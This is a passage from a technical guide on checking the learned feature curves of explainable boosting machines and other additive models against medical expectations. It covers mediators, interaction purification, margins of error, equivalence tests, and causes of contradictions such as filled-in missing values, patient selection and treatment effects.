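Averaging doesn't help if the model holds fixed something that the feature itself changes. Kidney function declines with age, and the pneumonia model that Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues used has a separate curve for BUN. Its age curve therefore compares older and younger patients with the same BUN. Any harm that age causes through the kidneys shows up in the BUN curve, whereas a study that adjusted only for sex would count it as part of the effect of age. Epidemiologists would call BUN a mediator because it lies on the causal path from age to death. The total effect of age includes the part that passes through the mediator, and the direct effect excludes it.

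Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the error of reading all the adjusted effects in one regression as the same kind of effect. The name refers to the second table of a medical paper, which often lists these effects together. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with smoking and age as the other variables. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. The HIV coefficient is then a total effect, but the smoking coefficient excludes smoking's effect through HIV infection, and the age coefficient excludes age's effect through smoking or HIV infection.

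An additive model's plots are such a table in graphical form. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model applies the same adjustments to all its variables, although a factor that must be adjusted for when estimating one variable's effect may be a mediator for another. Predictive models are also likely to include mediators, because their features are chosen for accuracy and mediators tend to predict the outcome well.

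Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, used records of 2,963,888 births in California to measure the difference. Their main model estimated how preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder marked by high blood pressure, affects the risk of a premature birth. It also included whether the mother had given birth prematurely before, which they assumed can affect the risk partly through preeclampsia. When they estimated the total effect of a previous premature birth in a model without preeclampsia, the risk ratio was 10% higher. Non-collapsibility cannot explain the change, because risk ratios are collapsible. The risk ratio for the mother's education, which they assumed has no effect on preeclampsia, changed by less than 1%.

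A 10% gap would hardly matter to a reviewer checking only whether the effect has the right direction. But the gap depends on how much of the effect passes through the mediators, and a model with dozens of laboratory results may hold fixed the mediators that carry most of it. A feature that acts only through measured mediators would have a flat curve, however harmful it is.

The curve can be wrong even as an estimate of the direct effect. Westreich and Greenland add to their example an unmeasured factor that influences both smoking and strokes. The model still gives the right effect for HIV, but the smoking coefficient is now confounded and so, less obviously, is the age coefficient. Suppose that people smoke less as they get older and that the unmeasured factor is stress, which makes them smoke more. Among people who smoke the same amount, the older ones will tend to be under more stress,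 so the age coefficient will include some of the effect of stress on strokes.

The remedy is to fit a separate model for each total effect. In the HIV example, Westreich and Greenland would estimate the effect of smoking without HIV in the model, and the effect of age without HIV or smoking. *Reflection on modern methods* likewise advises that a different exposure usually needs a different model. To check the pneumonia age curve against a published total effect, a reviewer would list the features that age can change, refit the model without them and take the contrast from the new age curve. The refitted model is needed only for this comparison. Dropping features also changes an odds ratio through non-collapsibility, so comparing marginal ratios from the two models gives a better estimate of how much the mediators account for.

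Sometimes nobody knows whether a feature is a mediator or a confounder. For example, a patient's other diseases may be partly a result of age and partly a result of poverty. The reviewer can fit the model with and without the feature and report both contrasts. If the published value is far from both, this uncertainty alone does not explain the gap.

### When an interaction term holds part of the effect

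If an interaction term involves the feature, then for a person whose second feature equals z, moving the first from a to b changes the score by

$$f_1(b) - f_1(a) + f_{12}(b,z) - f_{12}(a,z)$$

and the shape function f₁ may even slope the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues give an example:

$$\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1\,x_1 - 0.1\,x_2$$

The first term, the smaller of x₁ and x₂, is the interaction, and the two shape functions are −0.1x₁ and −0.1x₂. The score rises with x₁ at a slope of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 while x₁ is the smaller feature, and the slope becomes −0.1 only when x₁ is the larger one. But the shape function for x₁ falls everywhere, so a reviewer who expected x₁ to raise the score would record a contradiction along the whole curve.

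Suppose that the features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a given x₁, the chance that x₂ is larger is 1 − x₁, so the average slope is

$$(1 - x_1) - 0.1 = 0.9 - x_1$$

which is positive up to 0.9. To make the plot show this, one can move the interaction's averages into the shape functions. The average of min(x₁, x₂) over all values of x₂ is x₁ − x₁²/2. Subtracting it from the interaction and adding it to −0.1x₁ gives a new shape function, 0.9x₁ − x₁²/2 plus a constant. It rises by 0.4 between 0 and 1, where the old one fell by 0.1. Every prediction stays the same.

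This reallocation is the purification step in EBM training. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define a pure interaction as the part of an effect that no smaller set of features can account for, and give an algorithm that leaves only that part in the interaction term. In a model built from trees, the term is a grid of numbers with a row for each step of the first feature and a column for each step of the second. The algorithm subtracts each row's average from every number in the row and adds that average to the first feature's shape function at that step. It does the same with the columns and the second feature, and repeats until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the average of each shape function into the intercept.

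Take a model that adds 1 to the score when a patient has both of two risk factors, and nothing otherwise. Its two shape functions are flat, and the grid changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The row averages, 0 and 0.5, become the first factor's effect. The column averages of what remains, −0.25 and 0.25, become the second factor's effect. Each factor now has a contrast of 0.5, although the original plots showed no effect for either.

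That calculation gave all four combinations equal weight. If the factors are independent, the first factor's contrast is 0.9 when nine patients in ten have the second factor, and 0.1 when only one in ten has it. A purified curve is therefore an average over a particular population, and the weights should resemble the study's patients when the curve is compared with a published average. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues tried equal weights, weights based on the training data and a blend of the two, and found that the choice could change the curves dramatically.

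On real data, purification changes some learned effects hardly at all and others a great deal. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this. A model of intensive-care patients was fitted with its shape functions before its interactions, to keep the two apart. Purification hardly changed its age curve but considerably changed the curve for BUN, which takes part in many interactions. Around a BUN of 50, the curve's shape depended on the weights.

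To check whether software has purified a model, a reviewer can set a feature to one value for everybody, average the scores, and repeat this along the feature's range. Liu and Hiabu (2026) explain in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that, under a suitable convention, this average equals the intercept plus the feature's shape function. When features are correlated, a small mismatch may only mean that the software used different weights. They also warn that these averages hide the interaction. In the example with min(x₁, x₂), raising x₁ from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.24 to the score on average, but it adds 0.54 when x₂ is 0.9 and subtracts 0.06 when x₂ is 0.1.

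The right comparison for a published result about a subgroup is the full formula with z set to that subgroup's value, and purification does not change the answer it gives. This becomes laborious when a feature has many interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model of bicycle rentals in which the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven heat maps. The alternative it proposes draws separate curves for the hour on working days and days off, which a reviewer could compare directly with subgroup results.

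Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. In Pearce's imaginary population, the exposure doubles the risk for both men and women, so a study that reports risk ratios would find no interaction with sex. But the odds ratios are 2.67 for men and 2.25 for women, so an additive model on the log-odds scale would need an interaction term to fit the data exactly.

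## Testing direction, shape and size

The expectation and the learned effect will rarely match exactly, even when they are on the same scale. To decide whether the gap is larger than chance could produce, a reviewer needs a margin of error for the contrast, which the plot's error bars do not give.

### Margins of error from repeated fits

An EBM's error bars reflect how much a feature's curve varies, at each value of the feature, when the model is fitted many times. According to InterpretML's documentation for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the software trains 16 models by default. Each one learns from 85% of the data and uses the other 15% to decide when to stop training.

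The software also stores each model's curve, so a reviewer can compute the contrast in each one and take the standard deviation. Suppose three fits put the age curve at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 at age 80, and at 0.18, 0.27 and 0.38 at age 85. The height at each age varies by 0.2 across the fits, but the contrasts are 0.08, 0.07 and 0.08, because the whole curve moves up or down between fits and subtraction removes most of that movement. At other pairs of values, the errors may go in opposite directions, which makes the contrast less certain than either height.

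This standard deviation is still too small to use as a standard error. Any two of the models share most of their data, so they resemble each other more than models trained on separate groups of patients would. For a simple average, the standard deviation across random 85% subsamples is about √(0.15/0.85) ≈ 0.42 times the true standard error. Dividing by 0.42 gives a rough correction for a curve. More refits make the standard deviation more precise but don't remove the need for this correction.

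A full bootstrap avoids the problem of overlapping subsamples. You draw as many cases as the dataset contains, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. You then refit the model to that sample, record the contrast, and repeat the process a few hundred times. The 95% interval is the original contrast plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the recorded contrasts.

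Bootstrap intervals leave out any error that every refit repeats. A spline that rounds off a sharp peak will do so in every sample, so the refits will be similar but all wrong. In a simulation in *Inference for penalized spline regression* (2017), ordinary 95% intervals contained the true curve only 65% of the time at the worst point. Marra and Wood (2012), in *Coverage properties of confidence intervals*, argue that such intervals perform close to their stated level as long as the fit avoids heavy oversmoothing. Korolev (2026), in *Estimating Semiparametric and Nonparametric Fixed Effects Panel Data Models with mgcv*, points out that the formulas spline software uses in place of refits also usually treat the chosen amount of smoothing as if it were known in advance. No interval from a single method accounts for confounding or for uncertainty about which method to use.

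For EBMs, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, simulated datasets of 1,000 cases and built 95% intervals for the model's predictions from 250 bootstrap refits. The intervals contained the target value only 29% of the time with five features and 51% of the time with twenty. These figures may exaggerate the problem. On real datasets, the team could only check whether an interval contained an individual outcome. If the simulation used the same check, accurate intervals for the underlying average would also have failed. The paper's alternative method replaces the sum of trees with a running average, which allows a standard error to be calculated for each curve without refitting the model. Its intervals contained the target value about 95% of the time but were five to seven times as wide as the bootstrap intervals. The method so far handles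 only numerical outcomes.

### Bands for a whole curve

A plotted 95% band normally applies to one feature value at a time. The chance that it contains the entire true curve is much lower, because the curve could fall outside the band at any of many values. *Simultaneous intervals for smooths revisited* (2016), a post on the statistics blog From the Bottom of the Heap, fits a spline to 106 strontium measurements from a sediment core and simulates 10,000 curves consistent with the fit. Only 30% stay inside the 95% band along its whole length.

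The remedy is to widen the band by a factor that reflects each simulated curve's worst point. For each simulated curve f\*, the post finds the largest distance from the fitted curve f, measured in standard errors, and takes the 95th percentile of those distances:

$$c = \text{95th percentile of } \max_x \frac{|f^*(x) - f(x)|}{\text{se}(x)}$$

The result is 3.2, compared with about 2 for an ordinary band, so the new band is 1.6 times as wide. It contains 95% of the simulated curves. For an EBM, bootstrap refits can replace the simulated curves. *Autoregressive Wild Bootstrap Inference for Nonparametric Trends* (2018) describes a variant that widens the band until about 95% of the refitted curves fit entirely inside. Sixteen refits are too few for either calculation, because the 95th percentile of 16 numbers is close to the largest.

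A reviewer who chose two feature values in advance needs only the ordinary interval for their contrast. The wider band is for claims about the whole curve, such as whether an expert's drawing is compatible with the data. *What's wrong with simultaneous confidence bands* explains that pointwise bands cannot show this. The reviewer also has to centre the drawing by the model's convention before laying it over the band, or a correct shape may fall outside only because it sits too high.

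### Direction

The simplest test computes f(b) − f(a) and its interval for two feature values, a < b. If the score should rise with the feature, an interval entirely above zero supports the expectation, and one entirely below zero contradicts it. An interval that includes zero is inconclusive. Both values should lie where cases are plentiful, such as at the feature's 10th and 90th percentiles. In the pneumonia model, a comparison between age 103 and a younger age would depend on a handful of patients.

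The test's weakness is that it ignores the rest of the curve. To find reversals, a reviewer can move along the steps from left to right, keep track of the highest point so far, and calculate how far each step lies below it:

$$d_k = \max_{j \le k} f_j - f_k$$

Here f_k is the height of step k. Two figures summarise the result: the share of cases on steps where d_k exceeds a small tolerance, and the largest d_k. For a curve that should fall, the reviewer turns it upside down first. An invented age curve for 1,000 patients shows the calculation:

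| Age | Patients | Height | Drop below the highest point so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 300 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 250 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 65–69 | 80 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| 70–79 | 170 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 80–94 | 180 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 95 and over | 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With no tolerance, 10% of the patients lie in reversals, but most of them are on a step that is only 0.02 too low. A tolerance of 0.05 reduces the share to 2%, and the largest reversal is 0.20. Both the share of patients and the size of the largest reversal are worth reporting, because the size of a drop doesn't determine how many people it affects.

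A false spike near the left end can distort this measure. If the curve's height were 0.60 for ten teenagers, every older patient would count as part of a reversal. Isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls, handles this better. It would lower the curve by about 0.89 for the ten teenagers and raise it by about 0.03 for the other 290 patients under 50, so the size of the change shows where the problem is. InterpretML includes a function that applies isotonic regression to a curve, and a reviewer can run it on a copy of the model just to measure these changes.

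Random error inflates all these figures, because every estimated drop beyond the tolerance counts, even if the true effect is flat. Picking the largest drop and then computing an ordinary interval for it makes the drop look more certain than it is.

### Jumps and peaks

Contrasts and reversals do not distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) developed two automatic tests for EBM curves. They were looking for signs that doctors start treatment at round-number values, which can make recorded risk jump or turn downwards. They estimated the uncertainty of both tests from 100 refits.

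Their test for a jump compares the fitted curve with a version that has the jump ironed out. Suppose that the curve steps from one height to another at the value t_j. The test replaces the curve between the neighbouring cut points, t_{j−1} and t_{j+1}, with a straight line:

$$\tilde f(x) = f_{j-1} + \frac{x - t_{j-1}}{t_{j+1} - t_{j-1}}\,(f_{j+1} - f_{j-1})$$

Everything else in the model stays the same. The test statistic is the difference between the two versions' log-likelihoods, where a log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the outcomes that occurred:

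$$T = \ell(f) - \ell(\tilde f), \qquad \ell = \sum_i \left[\,y_i s_i - \log(1 + e^{s_i})\,\right]$$

In the second formula, y_i is 1 if patient i died and 0 otherwise, and s_i is the patient's full score. Only patients between the two neighbouring cut points affect T. The last line of the paper's derivation omits the log(1 + e^s) term, but an implementation should keep it, because without it a curve can do better merely by being more extreme.

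For example, suppose 200 patients are just below a treatment threshold and 40 of them die, while 200 are just above it and 20 die. Suppose also that the curve is level on either side, that patients and deaths are spread evenly across each step, and that the other features contribute the same amount for every patient. T is then about 1.36, so the outcomes are about four times as probable under the jump as under the straight line. This is weak evidence for a jump, even though the risk halves at the threshold, because the line also fits much of that change. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, T would be 13.6 and the ratio would be about 800,000.

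The test takes the curve, its cut points and the outcomes, and returns a value of T with an interval for each cut point. It commonly fails in two ways. If it uses the training data, it is biased towards finding jumps, because the algorithm chose the step heights to fit those same outcomes. It can also miss a real jump that the model has split across several narrow steps, because straightening one short stretch then changes very little. Such splitting is quite possible, since InterpretML allows up to 1,024 bins per feature by default.

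The second test looks for places where a curve changes direction. It calculates a slope around each cut point,

$$s_j = \frac{f_{j+1} - f_{j-1}}{t_{j+1} - t_{j-1}}$$

(the paper's printed numerator has a slip, corrected here), discards slopes of zero and keeps only the signs of the rest. A curve that rises and then falls might give

$$+\;+\;+\;+\;-\;+\;+\;+\;-\;-\;-\;+\;-\;-$$

Changepoint detection finds where the mix of pluses and minuses in such a sequence shifts. It compares how probable the signs are if the share of pluses stays constant with how probable they are if the share changes at a particular point. Here the best-fitting point is after the eighth sign, since seven of the first eight signs are pluses and only one of the remaining six is. The isolated minus near the start has little effect on the result, whereas a method that looked for any fall would flag it.

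Signs show the direction of a change but not its size. A long decline that adds up to only 0.01 can produce a clear changepoint, while a sudden drop of 0.5 between two rising stretches may produce only one or two minus signs and be missed. The changepoint test should therefore be reported with the height of the reversal and paired with the jump test, which catches sudden drops.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues searched for peaks, where risk rises and then falls, and ignored valleys. A valley is usually the healthy middle range of a measurement such as potassium. A peak means that patients with a more extreme reading have a lower recorded risk than patients with a moderate one, which often suggests that treatment lowered their risk. The pneumonia curve for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, has a valley at about 1 mg/dL, where healthy people are, and a peak at about 3.5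 mg/dL.

This rule applies when the model predicts a harm, such as death. If the model predicts survival instead, every curve flips, and valleys become suspicious rather than peaks. The rule also assumes that the reviewer has no more specific expectation. If the reviewer expects a curve to rise throughout, a valley contradicts that expectation as much as a peak does.

### Comparing two sizes

Suppose a published study gives an odds ratio of 1.5, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 1.7, and the model's contrast is 0.20, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.35. In log-odds, the published value is 0.41 (0.26 to 0.53).

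Two common shortcuts give opposite answers here. The intervals overlap between 0.26 and 0.35, which looks like agreement. But the published value of 0.41 lies outside the model's interval, which looks like a contradiction. The proper calculation takes the difference between the two estimates and works out the uncertainty of that difference. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are 0.068 for the study and 0.077 for the model. If the estimates come from separate data,

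$$\text{se} = \sqrt{0.068^2 + 0.077^2} = 0.103$$

$$0.21 \pm 1.96 \times 0.103 = 0.00 \text{ to } 0.41$$

The lower end of the interval for the difference is 0.004 before rounding, so the difference is just significant at the 5% level even though the two effects' intervals overlap. The published effect is 1.23 times the model's, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.50.

Overlap between confidence intervals is misleading because the standard error of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. When two equally precise 95% intervals just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006. Intervals that don't overlap show a significant difference, but when they overlap, the difference may or may not be significant.

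The result in the example depends on how the model's standard error is estimated. If the model's interval came from an EBM's default refits, the rough correction would raise the standard error from 0.077 to 0.18. The interval for the difference would then run from −0.18 to 0.59, and the difference would no longer be significant. That would be a poor reason to conclude that the model and the study agree, since neither would have changed.

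### Showing agreement

"Not significantly different" often means that there are too few data to tell. A model trained on a small dataset might have the same contrast of 0.20 with an interval of −0.60 to 1.00. That contrast doesn't differ significantly from the published value, but it also doesn't differ significantly from zero or from an effect in the wrong direction. If every non-significant difference counted as agreement, training a model on less data could make it easier to pass the check.

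Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The reviewer first sets a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter, and declares agreement only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a difference above δ and one to rule out a difference below −δ. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. Drug regulators use this method for generic medicines, typically requiring the 90% interval for the ratio of the amounts absorbed, generic to original, to lie between 80% and 125%.

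The table applies a margin of 0.25 to four invented comparisons, starting with the worked example.

| Published odds ratio | Learned contrast | Difference (90% interval) | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (1.3 to 1.7) | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.35) | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.37) | Yes, barely | Undecided |
| 1.5 (1.3 to 1.7) | 0.20 (−0.60 to 1.00) | 0.21 (−0.48 to 0.89) | No | Undecided |
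| 1.5 (1.45 to 1.55) | 0.35 (0.33 to 0.37) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | Yes | Agreement |
| 1.5 (1.3 to 1.7) | −0.30 (−0.45 to −0.15) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.87) | Yes | Disagreement |

The difference of 0.06 in the third row is statistically significant, but the estimates still agree because the difference is too small to matter at this margin. With enough data, almost any model will differ significantly from almost any published value, because no two groups of patients are exactly alike. A verdict of disagreement, as in the fourth row, requires the whole interval to lie beyond the margin.

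The margin should depend on the decision the model supports. A difference of 0.25 in log-odds, which researchers have also used as a cut-off to judge an automated audit, multiplies the odds by 1.28. It raises a patient's risk from 10% to 12.5%, or from 1% to about 1.3%. If a hospital admits everybody whose predicted risk is above 10%, a reviewer can add the proposed margin to the scores of the patients the effect applies to and count how many cross that threshold. If hardly anybody does, the margin is small enough. The reviewer has to choose the margin before seeing the difference, for the same reason that they have to set expectations before seeing the curves.

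Sometimes the published value is too imprecise for any model to pass. A 90% interval for the difference can fit inside ±0.25 only if its standard error is below 0.152, even when the estimated difference is zero. An odds ratio of 1.5 with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.0 already has a standard error of 0.153, before the model's own uncertainty is added. More training data cannot fix this, so the reviewer should either find a more precise reference value or test only the direction.

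### Many features and fresh data

Testing many curves at the 5% level will produce several false alarms. In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell fits an EBM to insurance records with the default settings and gets 85 feature curves. If all 85 matched their reference values apart from random error, a reviewer testing each for a difference would still expect about four significant results. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 99%. Direction tests give fewer false alarms, because a feature with a strong effect in the expected direction will rarely produce an interval on the wrong side of zero.

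The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 85 tests, a difference has to exceed 3.44 standard errors instead of 1.96. The worked example, at 2.0 standard errors, would no longer count as a contradiction. The correction also makes real contradictions harder to detect, which is a poor trade-off in an audit where rechecking a curve takes little effort and a dangerous curve may lead to deaths.

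The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a gentler alternative that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged curves. The reviewer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_k \le 0.10 \times \frac{k}{85}$$

where k is its position in the list. Flagging that curve and all those before it keeps the expected share of false alarms at or below 10%, at least when the tests are independent.

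Shape tests make the multiple-testing problem worse, because the jump test runs at every cut point and a single curve can have hundreds. One solution is to simulate datasets without jumps, refit the model to each, and compare the largest T on the original curve with the largest T from each refit. This gives one p-value per curve, and the reviewer can then correct for the number of curves. Equivalence tests need no correction when the claim is that every curve agrees with its reference value, because that claim requires every curve to pass its own test.

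A reviewer who finds a reversal by searching the curves can check it on cases that played no part in the fitting. This means setting aside perhaps 30% of the data before training. The 15% that each EBM refit sets aside is not a full substitute, because the algorithm uses it to decide when to stop. Once the reviewer has located a drop on the curve for feature x, the held-out cases just before and just after it go into a small logistic regression:

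$$\text{log-odds}_i = o_i + \alpha + D z_i$$

Here o_i is the model's score for case i without the contribution of x, and z_i is 0 before the drop and 1 after it. The regression estimates the constant α and the contrast D. If D is clearly negative, the drop is also present in the held-out cases, which could not have influenced the curve. This protects only against a drop that arose by chance. The hospital's treatment habits or recording errors could also produce a drop, and held-out patients from the same hospital share them.

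Holding out data helps least at the ends of a curve, where data are sparse and reversals are most common. In the invented age curve, holding out 30% of patients would leave six aged 95 and over in the held-out set. If their risk of death were about 30%, the standard error of D would be about 0.9, several times the drop of 0.20. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would require about 480 held-out patients of that age, even with an unlimited number of younger patients for comparison.

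## Tracing a contradiction to its cause

A reversal that also appears in held-out cases probably did not arise by chance, but it could still have several explanations. Caruana and colleagues list five for the small details in the pneumonia age curve: overfitting, correlation with other features, interaction with other features, unmeasured variables, and real events such as retirement. They could not tell which applied. A reviewer can often get further by working through the possible causes in the order below, which starts with checks that need only the training data and moves on to checks that need other people's records or a doctor who knows how the hospital works. The easier checks should come first because a simple cause can produce the same pattern as a complicated one. For example, a dip at a round number may look like the effect of a treatment rule when it is only the value somebody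 entered for missing readings.

| Possible cause | Typical appearance | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases | A reversal at the end of the range or beside a gap | Count the cases there and refit on other samples |
| Filled-in missing values | A spike or dip at one value, where many cases pile up | Refit without the filled-in cases |
| Omitted variable | A whole curve that is too steep, too flat or slopes the wrong way | Add the variable and refit |
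| Selection into the data | A known danger that looks harmless | Add people who never entered the dataset |
| Treatment | A drop at a decision threshold, or a peak followed by a fall | Plot the share of patients treated at each value, and see whether the drop moves when the threshold does |
| Wrong expectation | Any shape, as long as it recurs in unrelated data | Reread the column's definition and the evidence for the expectation |

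### Too few cases

Counting the cases takes a minute. If n patients have a risk of death p, the standard error of their log-odds is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

The standard error of the log-odds is 0.49 for 20 patients with a risk of 30%, so a drop of 0.2 among them means very little. For 500 such patients, it is 0.10.

In the pneumonia model, predicted risk falls as heart rate rises from 170 to 200 beats per minute, although a doctor would expect such a fast pulse to mean high risk. When Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the curve, it flagged the fall and listed limited data as one possible reason, since the confidence intervals there are wide. If sparse data caused the reversal, it should appear in only some of the models the reviewer refits on different subsamples, and it should usually be absent from a second dataset. The other distortions persist after refitting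 because every subsample contains them.

Narrow error bars don't prove that there are enough cases. Where the data have a gap, such as the one between heart rates of 40 and 120, refits can fill it in much the same way each time, and this agreement makes the error bars narrow.

### Missing values filled with a constant

The intensive-care curve for the P/F ratio, the measure of lung function, drops sharply at 332 because that average replaced missing readings, mostly those of healthier patients. A reviewer would see the drop with only some algorithms. Chang and colleagues fitted several kinds of additive model to these records, which cover about 24,500 hospital stays. The EBM showed the drop, and the team reports that XGBoost, which also uses boosted trees, had similar curves on this dataset. A fused lasso additive model (FLAM) showed it too. FLAM gives each feature value its own height and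 penalises differences in height between neighbouring values, so its curves stay flat except where the data strongly favour a jump. The spline smoothed the drop away and distorted the curve between 300 and 600, so it underestimated the risk of patients with real readings in that range.

The paper's conclusion groups FLAM with the spline as poor at detecting such artefacts. That matches the blood-pressure curves but not this one, where FLAM did well. Accuracy scores also do little to reveal the artefacts. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the EBM and FLAM both scored 83.4 and the spline scored 82.8. A reviewer who normally uses splines should therefore also fit a tree-based model, at least to look for sharp dips.

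To find a filled-in value, the reviewer can list the most common values in the column. Filling gaps with the average of the measured values leaves the column's average unchanged, so the reviewer can also calculate the average and check whether the dip falls on it. The same check works for the median. The reviewer then refits the model without the filled-in cases. If the dip disappears and the rest of the curve stays roughly where it was, the filling caused the dip. The shape of the dip also helps identify its cause. A filled-in value affects one point, and the curve returns to its earlier height on the other side, whereas a treatment threshold usually leaves the curve lower for some distance beyond it.

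The dip can still help the model predict, since a doctor's decision not to measure something is informative. But the prediction then depends on how missing values were filled in. If another hospital fills them in with its own average, say 345, its unmeasured patients will fall on a different step of the curve and get a higher predicted risk for no medical reason.

Sometimes nobody can run the check. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the database behind the pneumonia models stored a zero both when a reading was normal and when the medical record did not mention it. Caruana and colleagues noticed that patients with a zero for BUN, the measure of kidney function, had a low risk, and took this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. They may be right, but the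 zeros also include patients whose test was normal.

The curve for albumin, a blood protein that tends to be low in sick people, has a similar problem. Predicted risk rises as albumin increases from 0 to about 2.1 grams per decilitre, but a doctor would expect it to fall. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues attribute most of that rise to missing values recorded as zero, and mention a separate jump at 1.5. Refitting without the zeros would also remove the patients with normal albumin, so only the original charts could separate the two groups.

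### Factors and people missing from the data

An omitted variable tends to distort the whole curve, not just one stretch of it. If the model lacks a measure of how ill patients were on arrival, any drug that doctors reserve for the sickest will look harmful at every dose. If the missing variable is available, the reviewer can add it, refit the model and see how far the contrast moves, though adding a mediator moves it too.

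When nobody recorded the variable, the reviewer can still work out how strong it would have to be. Suppose that a hidden factor multiplies the risk of death by R, and that it is present in a share p₁ of the people with the feature and p₀ of the people without it. If the feature itself has no effect, the records will show a risk ratio of

$$\frac{1 + p_1(R-1)}{1 + p_0(R-1)}$$

With R = 2, p₁ = 20% and p₀ = 50%, the ratio is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. A factor that doubles the risk of death could therefore make a harmless condition appear to cut that risk by a fifth, but in this example the factor has to be two and a half times as common among people without the condition. An expert may know whether such a factor exists.

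Selection can produce a false link even when the feature and the hidden factor are unrelated in the population. Suppose 1,000 people with asthma and 1,000 without it catch pneumonia, and 200 in each group have a severe case. Among people without asthma, 20% of those with severe cases and 1% of those with mild cases die. Asthma raises both risks by half, to 30% and 1.5%. The hospital admits everyone with a severe case and everyone with asthma, but only a tenth of the people with mild cases and no asthma.

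| | Without asthma | With asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among all 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) | 72 (7.2%) |
| People admitted | 280 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among those admitted | 41 (14.6%) | 72 (7.2%) |

In the example, asthma makes death one and a half times as likely in the whole population, but it appears to halve the risk in the hospital's records. This happens because most admitted patients with asthma are mild cases, while most of those without it are severe. Treatment doesn't contribute to the difference, since each patient's risk is the same at home as in hospital.

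A model that included severity would recover the true effect. Hospital data contain partial measures of severity, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, which should reduce the distortion but probably won't remove it, because doctors also react to things the data don't record. The decisive check is to add people who were never in hospital. A reviewer who can't get their records can at least list the steps a person had to go through to appear in the dataset, and ask whether the feature made any of them more likely.

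### Treatment

An invented example shows how effective treatment can bend a curve. Suppose that the risk of death without treatment is 5% for every mg/dL of creatinine in the blood. Treatment holds the risk at 10% whatever the level, and doctors use it more often as creatinine rises:

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Risk if untreated | Share treated | Risk in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
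| 3 | 15% | 20% | 14% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| 5 | 25% | 80% | 13% |
| 6 | 30% | 95% | 11% |

Recorded risk peaks at 4 and then falls, even though the underlying risk keeps climbing. If every doctor started treatment at exactly 3.5, recorded risk would rise to 17.5% and then immediately drop to 10%. The best point to start treatment would be 2, where the treated and untreated risks are equal.

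Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues simulated eight situations of this kind by combining four assumptions about treatment (it flattens the risk, limits it, lowers the measurement itself or gives everybody the same benefit) with two about doctors (they follow a treatment threshold strictly or loosely). When the threshold was too high, strict adherence produced a sudden drop in recorded risk, and loose adherence produced a peak followed by a decline. The simulations show that treatment can produce both shapes, but other causes could produce them too.

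The team then looked for these shapes in real records, using the tests for jumps and peaks described earlier. Besides the pneumonia data, they used three successive sets of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital (MIMIC-II, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV). With MIMIC-IV, they could also plot how often patients received particular treatments at each value of a measurement.

For creatinine, the risk of death in MIMIC-IV is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and falls steeply above that, more so than in MIMIC-III. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock, rises sharply at 3 and again at 6. The pneumonia patients, treated in 1987 and 1988, show a similar pattern, with creatinine above 5 linked to better survival. Two widely used illness severity scores, APACHE II and SOFA, have a cut-off at 3.5, close to the peak in the pneumonia curve.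 The team suggests that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from the care that the worst cases already receive.

As a doctor would expect, the sodium curve shows low risk in the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L and rising risk on both sides of it. But in all three generations of records, risk falls again above 150, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. In MIMIC-IV, doctors give more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium above about 150. The team attributes this pattern to doctors treating severe cases aggressively and undertreating mild ones.

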